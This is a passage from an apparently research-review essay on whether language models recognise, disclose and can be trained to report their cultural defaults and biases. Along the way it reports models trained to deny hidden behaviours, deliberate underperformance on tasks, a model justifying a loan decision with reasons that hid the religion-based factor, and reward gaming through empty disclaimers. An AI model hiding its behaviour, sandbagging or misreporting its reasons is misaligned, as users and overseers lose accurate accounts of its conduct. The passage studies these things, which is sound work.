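But the largest group, 17.5% of all replies, gave a correct local answer and added the American one. One model, asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, replied that the code depended on location and listed those for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as American intrusion, though it also discloses fairly well that the answer depends on where the user is. They found that training models to follow instructions made them list more answers, and that the models whose lists grew most also gave the American answer more often (*r* = 0.95). A model can therefore tell users that the answer varies and still use the United States as the default comparison.

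All of these questions have factual answers. Models seem much less likely to leave the answer open on matters of value. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of its advice. The figures come from different models and measures, but the gap is very large. The gap also makes sense, because a question about unemployment insurance is obviously missing a country, while the question about the care home looks complete.

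### Knowing who is asking and using it

A model might leave out an assumption because it has no information about the reader or because it doesn't use the information it has. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) separated these explanations with a dataset called CAPRI. They chose units of measurement because most countries have one standard, so there is a right answer for each user.

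The researchers used 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price, with users from ten countries. In a typical conversation, the user shows the model a picture of a thermometer and asks for the temperature. Earlier messages contain clues to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format, so the model should answer 40 °C, not 104 °F. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model directly which country the user came from.

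After a single clue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and almost always with more clues. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. It started at 30% to 60% correct, because a model can often guess a plausible unit from the picture alone. Even when users stated where they were from, the models chose the wrong unit more often than they misidentified the country. People playing the chatbot's part chose the right unit over 85% of the time, so the clues were clear enough to use.

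The models chose better units when they could reason step by step before answering, and they improved further when they were instructed to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Qwen and Gemma models almost closed the gap, but smaller models from the same families still fell well short.

The models could identify the user's country and the units people there use, but they often failed to combine the two. This resembles the earlier finding that models can predict how people in a country would answer a survey but don't use this when someone from that country asks them for an opinion. *The Culture Within* (2026) makes the same distinction between encoding a norm and relying on it. A model's ability to list everything a Korean family might consider doesn't show that it used any of this when writing the advice.

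Self-description looks even less reliable when the models have no clues about the user's country. When asked to guess it, they mostly declined, but the country they named most often was the United States. Qwen3-VL-32B named it 94% of the time. Yet when the models had to give a measurement, they mostly used metric units, which few Americans use in daily life, although they gave prices in dollars. If Qwen had added "I am assuming you are American" to a temperature in Celsius, it would have misdescribed its own answer.

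Units are also much simpler than values. A model can safely switch to Celsius for a French reader without saying so, but the fact that a reader is Korean doesn't settle what she owes her mother. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting too much to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. When a model gives advice about values, stating its assumption is therefore safer than silently replacing it with a guess. Reasoning about the reader might also help, for instance by first working out what she would have to believe for the advice to suit her, but the study did not test that.

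### Disclaimers followed by what they disclaim

A model can discuss culture in an answer without stating its own assumptions. *Computational Orientalism* looks for such answers in conversations about the Middle East, using the literary scholar Edward Said's critique of Western writing about the region. GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a small model from Abu Dhabi, both answered 140 opening questions, each with three follow-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored every conversation from 0 to 3 on seven patterns, including treating the region as a single whole, describing its people as passive, and attributing its conflicts to culture but Western conflicts to institutions.

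The scores measure how an explanation is built, so a polite answer with no stereotypes can still score high. Both models scored highest for using Western ways of analysing politics as if they were not specifically Western (2.49 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for Falcon). The care-home answer similarly treats individual choice as common sense.

The paper uses "Said-washing" for replies that disclaim generalization and then generalize. A typical reply starts with a statement that the Middle East is enormously diverse, then describes what "Middle Eastern societies" are like. The scorer flagged this in 88% of GPT-4's conversations and 63% of Falcon's. In 125 conversations, a later question directly challenged GPT-4's framing. GPT-4 usually added caveats but kept the framing, and changed its approach in only 24 conversations (19%).

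Such a disclaimer is, on its face, a statement about the region and not about the answer. It could still reflect self-knowledge if the model used it mainly when it was about to generalize. One could measure this as

information in the disclaimer = share of generalizing answers that contain it − share of other answers that contain it

If the disclaimer appeared in 90% of answers that generalize and 88% of answers that don't (invented figures), a reader who saw it would learn almost nothing about whether the answer generalizes. The published figures can't show how large the real difference is, because the flag counts a disclaimer only when the pattern comes after it.

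*Computational Orientalism* argues that the disclaimer is a learned phrase, because training text often combines such disclaimers with sweeping analysis and later training rewards the disclaimer without changing the analysis. The paper did not test this explanation, though it fits the evidence that post-training teaches models to present themselves agreeably. GPT-4 did better when the question itself pointed out the problem. Asked whose experience disappears when people generalize about a region, it named Kurds, Yazidis and Berbers, among others, and scored 0 on all seven patterns.

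The percentages are uncertain. One language model scored every conversation, and the paper reports no statistic for its agreement with people. The researcher revised the scoring rules on 20 pilot conversations until the model's scores informally matched the researcher's own. Applying the flag also requires a difficult judgement about whether the diversity an answer acknowledges changes the explanation that follows. Some questions asked the models to compare "Middle Eastern" and "Western" contexts, so an answer built around those two units was partly following the user. The flag applies to a whole conversation of four replies, so the share of individual replies with the problem could be much lower than 88%.

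The pattern is easy to recognize and probably real, but these figures are a poor guide to how common it is, especially in current models, since the conversations date from October 2024 to January 2025. Human readers could check the flag by deleting the disclaimer. If nothing in the rest of the answer then seems out of place, the disclaimer had no effect on it.

### Factors missing from the written reasoning

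Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assumption might appear there even if the answer omits it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to look for factors that change a model's decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but rarely appear in its reasoning.

Their method is automatic. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion or writing style. For each factor, a model rewrites many applications in two versions that differ only in that factor, and the model under test decides on both. The size of the effect is

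effect = approval rate with the factor − approval rate without it

A statistical test then checks whether the flipped decisions went in one direction more often than expected by chance. Finally, another model reads the reasoning behind those decisions. If the factor is cited as a reason in at most 30% of them, the researchers call it an unverbalized bias. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

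They tested seven models. The effects most closely related to culture were these:

| Factor in the application | Decision | Model | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 |
| Better Spanish | Job interview | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |
| Proficient English | Loan | Gemma 3 12B | +3.5 |
| Proficient English | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
| Proficient English | Loan | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 |
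| Formal tone | Loan | Gemma 3 12B | +3.3 |
| Formal tone | Loan | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another in a pair that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified the rejection by the applicant's debt relative to income, but in the approval it wrote that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across all the flipped decisions, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its replies. The job description in the Spanish case didn't mention languages, and a follow-up test suggested that QwQ was responding partly to an ethnic or cultural association, not only to the ability to speak another language.

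Leaving the factor out is not always a mistake. Each version of an application got only one response, so some decisions may have flipped by chance rather than because of religion. Chance can't explain why the flips favoured one group, though. The model that checked the reasoning agreed with people 84% of the time. The researchers also tested their method by telling a model to favour certain applicants and either hide this or say so. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

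Mentioning a factor doesn't make the explanation accurate either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The researchers count such a dismissal as citing the factor, so a model could pass the test by falsely denying that the factor mattered. The disclaimers about the Middle East have the same weakness.

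Cultural defaults would be harder to find with this method, because the care-home question contains no sentence about autonomy to delete, and the model that suggests the factors may share the default. Still, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that researchers could replace the approval decision with a count of how often an answer mentions something. For the care-home question, they could vary the country, count mentions of family duty and check whether any reply mentions that the country made a difference.

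### When an answer should state what it assumes

The obvious objection to disclosure is that almost every answer assumes something, so users would soon stop reading lists of assumptions. Wang and Suresh, who favour disclosure, admit that frequent clarifying questions slow a conversation, particularly for newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. Long comparisons of several countries are also hard to read.

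Most answers may not need a warning about cultural defaults. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite questions that people had asked chatbots. About 9% of the answers defaulted to American laws, institutions, norms or framing, and access to web search did not reduce this. But many of the questions, such as whether lithium batteries can explode, have the same answer everywhere, so the share must be higher among questions whose answers depend on place. The figure also covers only English questions, and a judge might not recognise advice that favours individual choice as American.

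These are good arguments against routine disclosure, but they don't count against a sentence in the few answers that need one. A disclosure is worth including when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the assumption doesn't fit the reader and she fails to notice, *L* is the harm this would do, and *c* is the cost of reading the extra sentence. A French cook who reads an oven temperature in Fahrenheit will usually notice at once, so *p* is small. With an emergency number, *L* is enormous. In the care-home case both are considerable, since the decision is hard to undo and the assumption looks like ordinary good sense, while the sentence takes a few seconds to read.

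OpenAI already asks for something like this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a guideline from the company's Model Spec that tells models to state assumptions and to ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". OpenAI itself writes that its models should "clarify assumptions and uncertain details" when working out what a user wants. Neither phrase specifies which assumptions matter enough to mention, and a model that detects nothing unusual in its care-home advice will not treat a clarification as appropriate.

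For legal and administrative questions, Wang and Suresh propose that the model either ask for the country or say at the start which country's rules it is using. This works less well for the daughter, because if she replied "South Korea", the model would still have to guess how much her family resembles other Korean families. It would do better to ask what her mother and siblings expect.

Some users will find even a short disclosure patronizing. Ceron and colleagues leave open who should decide how to weigh users' autonomy against protective disclaimers, and note that the answer may differ between cultures. It is also unknown whether disclosures help people notice that an answer doesn't apply to them or merely give them more to check, and Wang and Suresh call for studies of this.

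A developer could start with the subjects on which surveys show the widest disagreement between countries, such as homosexuality, and tell the model to state the assumption it starts from whenever it gives advice on those subjects. The model would not need to introspect to follow this rule. But it could easily state a plausible assumption that had little to do with its advice, so someone would still have to check the stated assumption against the model's answers.

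## Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training rewards good answers to users and never checks what a model says about itself, so it does little to teach the model about its own habits. Several groups have therefore finetuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to describe themselves correctly. Searches of research papers up to November 2026 found no study that did this for a cultural or political lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) combines finetuning with data from the World Values Survey, but its aim is to reduce a model's misalignment. The experiments described here trained models to report other behaviour, such as choosing a flat or answering yes.

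### Predicting the next reply

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues finetuned models to answer questions about a reply they had not yet written. They also trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it relied on more than those records. Its predictions also stayed good after further finetuning changed its behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized the records.

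Singh and colleagues point out that the first model could have gained this advantage by working out its reply internally and then identifying the property in question from that reply, which requires no knowledge of its habits.

### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

Betley and colleagues studied something closer to habits in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They finetuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking risks, then asked the models about themselves without hinting at it. The models could often describe the tendency. These descriptions couldn't have been copied from articles about AI, because finetuning had introduced the tendency.

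This is encouraging for the prospect of models reporting their cultural defaults, which post-training also teaches largely by example. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note two possible explanations in *Self-Interpretability*. The models may have had access to their own tendency to act boldly, or learning to act that way may also have taught them to call themselves bold.

Plunkett and colleagues asked models to describe themselves with numbers rather than a broad label. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave him a random weight from −100 to 100 for each feature, and he chose the flat with the higher weighted total. The weights never appeared in the training data, and the models couldn't guess them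 from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

In separate conversations, the models made new choices for each shopper and stated how heavily they weighed each feature. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices. They then finetuned the models on correct reports for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. A third experiment used 100 new shoppers. The models had learned no preferences for these shoppers, so they had to rely on their own ideas. The table shows how well reported weights correlated with actual ones.

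| Preferences | Training in reporting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the examples | No | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned from the examples | Yes, on other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | No | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | Yes, on other shoppers | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As a check, the original models, which had not been trained on the shoppers' choices, also reported weights. These weights barely correlated with the learned ones (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models' reports reflected what they had learned.

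The last two rows matter most for cultural defaults because nobody had deliberately taught the models those preferences. They are also the hardest to interpret. A model that chooses cereal for Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, relies on common ideas about what such a man would like, and another model could have guessed many of the same weights. Plunkett and colleagues did not run that comparison, so the training may have taught the models to express common sense as numbers. It is also unclear whether the models introspected or had simply stored the right answers along with the preferences.

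Such reports don't emerge in every model. Atkinson and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the same kind of task, then repeated the training with versions from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences, and two of the smaller ones ended up tending to report the opposite of what they chose. A 14-billion-parameter version that had failed to report its preferences did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough in the network for the parts that put things into words to use it. If so, two models could give the same advice about care homes but differ in whether they can describe the preference behind it.

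### One added module for hundreds of altered copies

A developer can't write out the correct self-description for a habit that nobody has noticed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by training a general ability to self-report. They started with one model, Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments, and made as many as 682 altered copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, another always chose the cheapest home, and another downplayed fire risks. They usually made a copy by instructing the original model to behave a certain way, filtering its replies, and finetuning the copy on the remaining replies with the instruction removed.

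For each copy they wrote a first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". They then trained a single small add-on, the introspection adapter, across the copies. At each step they attached the adapter to several copies, asked general questions about unusual habits, and adjusted only the adapter to make each copy give its own description. Because the copies shared the adapter and many of the questions, the adapter had to learn to draw on whatever made each copy different.

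They kept a tenth of the behaviours out of this stage and used the copies with those behaviours in a second round. In that round, a judge model scored the reports from 1 to 10, and they trained the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones.

The results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the behaviour is. On new behaviours of the same general types, adapters for Qwen models gave a correct description 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed under 10% at every size. A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or subtly promoting Russia's interests. An AI investigator with access to the Llama adapter included the right behaviour in its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. In another test, a model admitted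 16 of 52 trained habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never admitted the goal that connected them.

Shenoy and colleagues say that the adapter often reports behaviours from its training set that a model does not have, especially when they attach it to the original model. They also tested it on two models that deliberately underperformed on some tasks. It claimed deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from those models, but also in 15.8% of replies from models not known to do this.

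A cultural default is already in the original model, so every copy of that model has it too. An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues comes close to this situation. They started from an AuditBench model with a hidden behaviour, gave its copies other behaviours, and trained an adapter to report only those other behaviours. They tried this with two hidden behaviours, which the adapter revealed in 8% and 10% of replies. When they instead added the hidden behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, the rates were zero.

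So a habit that every copy shares is harder to report, but still possible. A cultural default might be harder still. The behaviours tested were odd ones, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and training an adapter on questions about peculiarities would not teach it to mention respect for a mother's independence. The judge was also lenient, accepting "I have issues with response length" as a correct report from a model whose replies were too long. A report that a model "has issues with family duty" might pass too, but the daughter would not learn from it whether the advice overstates duty or ignores it.

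### Training on a record changes the record

Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models' predictions about themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general, also tried to train self-knowledge in. They finetuned four models on their own measured behaviour, using questions in 151 categories that Anthropic had generated with a language model. Some questions are worded so that "yes" affirms a behaviour, others so that "no" does. The main quantity was

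gap = share of answers that affirm the behaviour when "yes" affirms it − share when "no" affirms it

If a model affirms a behaviour in 80% of the first kind and 55% of the second (invented figures), the gap is 0.25, and the model leans towards answering yes. Models agree at similar overall rates but have very different gaps, so predicting a model's gap requires knowledge of that model.

They built three training sets:

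- **Rates.** The model sees several questions of one kind and learns to state how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes, for example 83.
- **Differences.** The prompts are similar, but the model learns how far its rate is above or below that of a typical model, for example −17.
- **Next replies.** In 30,000 examples modelled on those of Binder and colleagues, the model sees one prompt and learns to predict a property of its reply, such as the second word.

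After one round of training, Blandfort and Pawar measured the models' behaviour again, on 40 categories they had left out of the training. The first three columns of figures are correlations, labelled as in their paper. Drift is how much the gap had changed.

| Model | Prediction and own behaviour, before training | Prediction and own behaviour, after training | Trained model's prediction and the old behaviour | Drift |
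|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

All four models predicted their own answers better after training. But the training also changed how they answered, in Llama's case by about 27 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes how it answered before training, and that checking a model's predictions against those earlier answers overstates its self-knowledge.

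The table's labels contradict this for Llama. They show its predictions fitting its new behaviour (0.934) much better than its old behaviour (0.736), which would be a favourable result. Only Qwen's row matches the text. The two Llama figures may have been swapped. A footnote calls the figure for Llama's new behaviour a conservative estimate because it rests on only 100 items. That description fits 0.736 but would be strange for 0.934, since even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.98. Until the discrepancy is resolved, Llama's results are weak evidence for either conclusion.

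Under both readings, the more a model drifts, the more it matters which behaviour one checks against. The two figures after training differ by less than 0.01 for DeepSeek and Gemma, by 0.10 for Qwen and by 0.20 for Llama, in the same order as the drift. Low drift doesn't guarantee accuracy, since DeepSeek drifted least and still had a correlation of only about 0.72.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. If *M*₀ is the original model, each round of training produces

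*M*ₙ₊₁ = *M*₀ finetuned on the measured behaviour of *M*ₙ

The first round trains *M*₀ on a record of its own behavior and produces *M*₁, which may behave differently. One can then measure *M*₁, train *M*₀ on that record instead, and repeat. The process has reached a fixed point when the new model's behavior matches the record used to train it. Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Nobody has shown that a model that drifts as Llama did would ever reach one.

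### How far the training carried over

The improvement was narrow. On the discrimination test, training on rates improved self-reports in all four models, most of all in Gemma, where the correlation rose by 0.408. However, the training had also made Gemma behave more like other models, so even a prediction that never consulted Gemma improved by 0.119. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this:

self-specific gain = 0.408 − 0.119 = 0.289

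The gains for the other three were 0.135 for DeepSeek, 0.092 for Llama and 0.065 for Qwen. DeepSeek's gain is misleading because its self-reports improved by only 0.040, and the rest comes from its behaviour becoming less typical. The gains for Llama and Qwen are also doubtful, since another table in the paper excludes both from this test because their behaviour was too unreliable to score. Only Gemma's gain is convincing. Training on differences raised Gemma's gain to 0.403 but did not help DeepSeek on this test.

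Training on rates did little to improve the models' self-reports about other behaviour. Averaged over the evaluations, it raised the correlation between self-reports and behaviour by at most 0.04 in any model. Gemma's and Llama's self-reports about giving in to users got worse.

Training models to predict their next replies made those predictions much more accurate. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6% and another Qwen model's from 34.2% to 70.2%, which supports the finding of Binder and colleagues. Yet Llama's reports of how often it does things hardly improved (0.18 to 0.19), and the Qwen model's improved only a little (0.13 to 0.20). A model can learn to predict each reply without learning what it usually does, which is what the daughter needs to know when she asks whose values the advice reflects.

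### Checking reports against current behaviour

A method that keeps measuring the model during training could avoid teaching it an outdated record of its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe its behaviour and separately test how it behaves. They reward descriptions that predict what the model currently does, so the training target changes as the model changes.

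Pres and colleagues first tried this with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They trained a model to produce realistic series of flips for all the coins, but taught it the actual chances for only half of them. They then rewarded it for stating chances that matched its own flips, using 40 of the remaining 50 coins. On the last 10 coins, which they left out of this training, the match between stated chances and flips rose from *R*² = 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model taught the true chances of the other 90 coins did no better (0.62).

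In a second experiment, the model described when it refuses requests, and another model used that description to predict its refusals. The accuracy of these predictions rose from 36% to 92%.

The method can also work in reverse, changing the model's behaviour to fit its description. For refusals, this reduced the share of harmful requests in a standard test that the model failed to handle safely from 15.0% to 0.5%. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar objective for character traits in general, so that the traits a model declares would predict how it acts. For cultural defaults, it matters a great deal whether training changes the description or the behaviour. If a model describes its advice as family-centred when it is individualistic, correcting the description gives the model self-knowledge, but changing the advice to match affects what users are told. A developer may want that change,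 but it shouldn't happen as a side effect of making a model consistent.

Vague descriptions are another danger. "I respect each family's values" is consistent with almost any reply about a care home, so a judge that only looks for contradictions would reward it. The coins prevent this because the model has to give a number.

A model's report about itself can be correct without depending on what it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals. After ordinary finetuning, the reports bypassed the signals they were supposed to describe. Changing the signals during training, so that the correct reports changed too, fixed this. A model that has memorized "5 out of 100" for care homes has the same fault, since it would still report 5 after an update changed its advice.

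### A training design for cultural defaults

These results suggest how researchers might train a model to report its cultural defaults. They would first measure the model's survey answers and its advice separately, because the two can conflict. They would ask the survey questions in several wordings and compare the model's answers with those of people in many countries. For the advice, they might send 100 requests on each of 50 topics and have people count the replies that mention family duty.

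The researchers would then turn the results into questions and answers. One question might be "If 100 users asked you in English about a care home for a parent, how many of your replies would mention family duty?", with the measured count as the answer. For the survey, a correct answer might be that the model's responses to divisive questions are about as close to Germans' responses as to Dutch people's. Some questions should ask how the model differs from other models, most of which lean the same way. They would exclude some topics and all Arabic questions from training.

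After the training they would measure everything again. The results might look like this, with invented figures for replies that mention family duty:

| Topic and language | Count before training | Count after training | Trained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, English (used in training) | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| Wedding, English (used in training) | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| A parent's illness, English (new topic) | 10 | 18 | 16 |
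| Care home, Arabic (new language) | 40 | 44 | 9 |

The first prediction differs from the old record by only |6 − 5| = 1. It differs from the new count, for the model that users now talk to, by |6 − 20| = 14, because so many questions about family duty have made the model mention it more. The researchers could run another round with the new counts, or reward predictions for matching the model's current behaviour, as Pres and colleagues did.

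The prediction on the new topic looks like a success, but it needs to be compared with that of another model trained on the same questions and answers. If that model predicts 17, the first model has learned a general pattern about advice and has no advantage in describing itself. The Arabic prediction fails because the model applied what it learned about its English replies. Training carried over so little in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments that a developer will probably need records in every language that matters.

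Here too, finetuning the trained model on advice that puts family duty first would show whether it is only reciting a memorized answer, because a reciting model would still predict 6 for the care home. To prevent recitation, the researchers could borrow from Shenoy and colleagues and train one adapter across many copies of the model with different cultural defaults, each paired with its own counts, so that no single memorized answer would be right for all of them. This would take a lot of compute, and the default that all the copies inherit from the original might still be the hardest to report.

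### Letting the model read its record

Instead of training the model, a developer could give it measurements of its behaviour to read, in the system prompt or in a file it can search. In Blandfort and Pawar's prediction tests, seeing their measured behaviour in other situations helped models somewhat. They also tested whether a model is especially good at using its own record, by having each of six models read the records of all six on five evaluations. Predictions from a model's own record correlated with behaviour at 0.24, and predictions from another model's record at 0.25. Telling the model whose record it was reading made no difference either.

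The useful information was therefore in the record, and any capable reader could have used it. The daughter needs a correct statement about the advice, whatever its source, though this result would disappoint someone studying introspection. The tests were also harder than practical use requires, because the models had to predict situations that the record left out. If the record contains a count for care-home advice in Arabic, the model only has to look it up.

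A record is easier to keep accurate than a finetuned model. The developer can replace and date it after each update, and reading it doesn't alter the model's weights. But a model that has just read that it rarely mentions family duty may start mentioning it, much as answering a questionnaire changed models' later behaviour in the same conversation. The developer should therefore measure the model with the record in its context, so a milder form of the fixed-point problem remains. The model still has to guess about topics that nobody has measured. It also has to recognize that the record is relevant when a user asks only what to do about her mother.

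### What a reward for disclosure would teach

Training could target that last step by rewarding answers that state their assumptions. But if a judge rewards disclosures where they are needed and doesn't penalize them elsewhere, the model can get the full reward by adding "customs differ between cultures" to every answer. This would produce more of the empty disclaimers that some models already write.

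Researchers who train models to describe images have met a similar problem, because a model can please a judge by hedging about everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reduces the reward for this:

new reward = reward × exp(−*c* × max(0, hedges − free hedges))

Here *c* sets how severe the penalty is, and longer descriptions can include more hedges before it applies. With *c* = 0.2 (an invented value), a description two hedges over the limit keeps exp(−0.4), or 67%, of its reward. The same formula would discourage a model from attaching five cultural caveats to a recipe. It wouldn't help the model choose the right caveat for the care home, and the model could still add one stock caveat to every answer without penalty.

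Leaving disclosure out of the reward is risky too. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure. The model had already learned to admit when an attempt had failed, but the reward counted only correct solutions. Across the 20 runs, it solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, while the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, that share ranged from 19% to 85% when the only change was how the computer split up the calculations, which affects only rounding. Disclosure of cultural assumptions could be just as fragile, and a developer could lose it from one version of a model to the next without deliberately changing anything.

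Feng and colleagues also tested the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A developer could probably make a disclosure reliable in the same way by tying it to an explicit cue, such as the word "inheritance", but a model needs no self-knowledge to follow such a rule.

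Stock disclaimers may also do harm. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that users may see honesty or self-awareness in a sentence like "this may be inaccurate or incomplete." The daughter might trust the advice more because it came with a remark about cultures, even though the remark was unrelated to what the advice left out.

A better reward would depend on whether the disclosure tells a reader something about this particular answer. The judge could see only the disclosure and predict what the advice treats as settled and what it omits, then repeat the task with a disclosure taken from a different answer:

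reward = accuracy with the answer's own disclosure − accuracy with another answer's disclosure

The reward is the difference between the judge's two accuracy rates. If the judge is right 70% of the time with either one, the reward is zero, which is what a stock sentence would earn. "This advice treats the move as your mother's decision alone" might raise accuracy with the first to 90% and earn 0.2. The judges would have to include people from several cultures.
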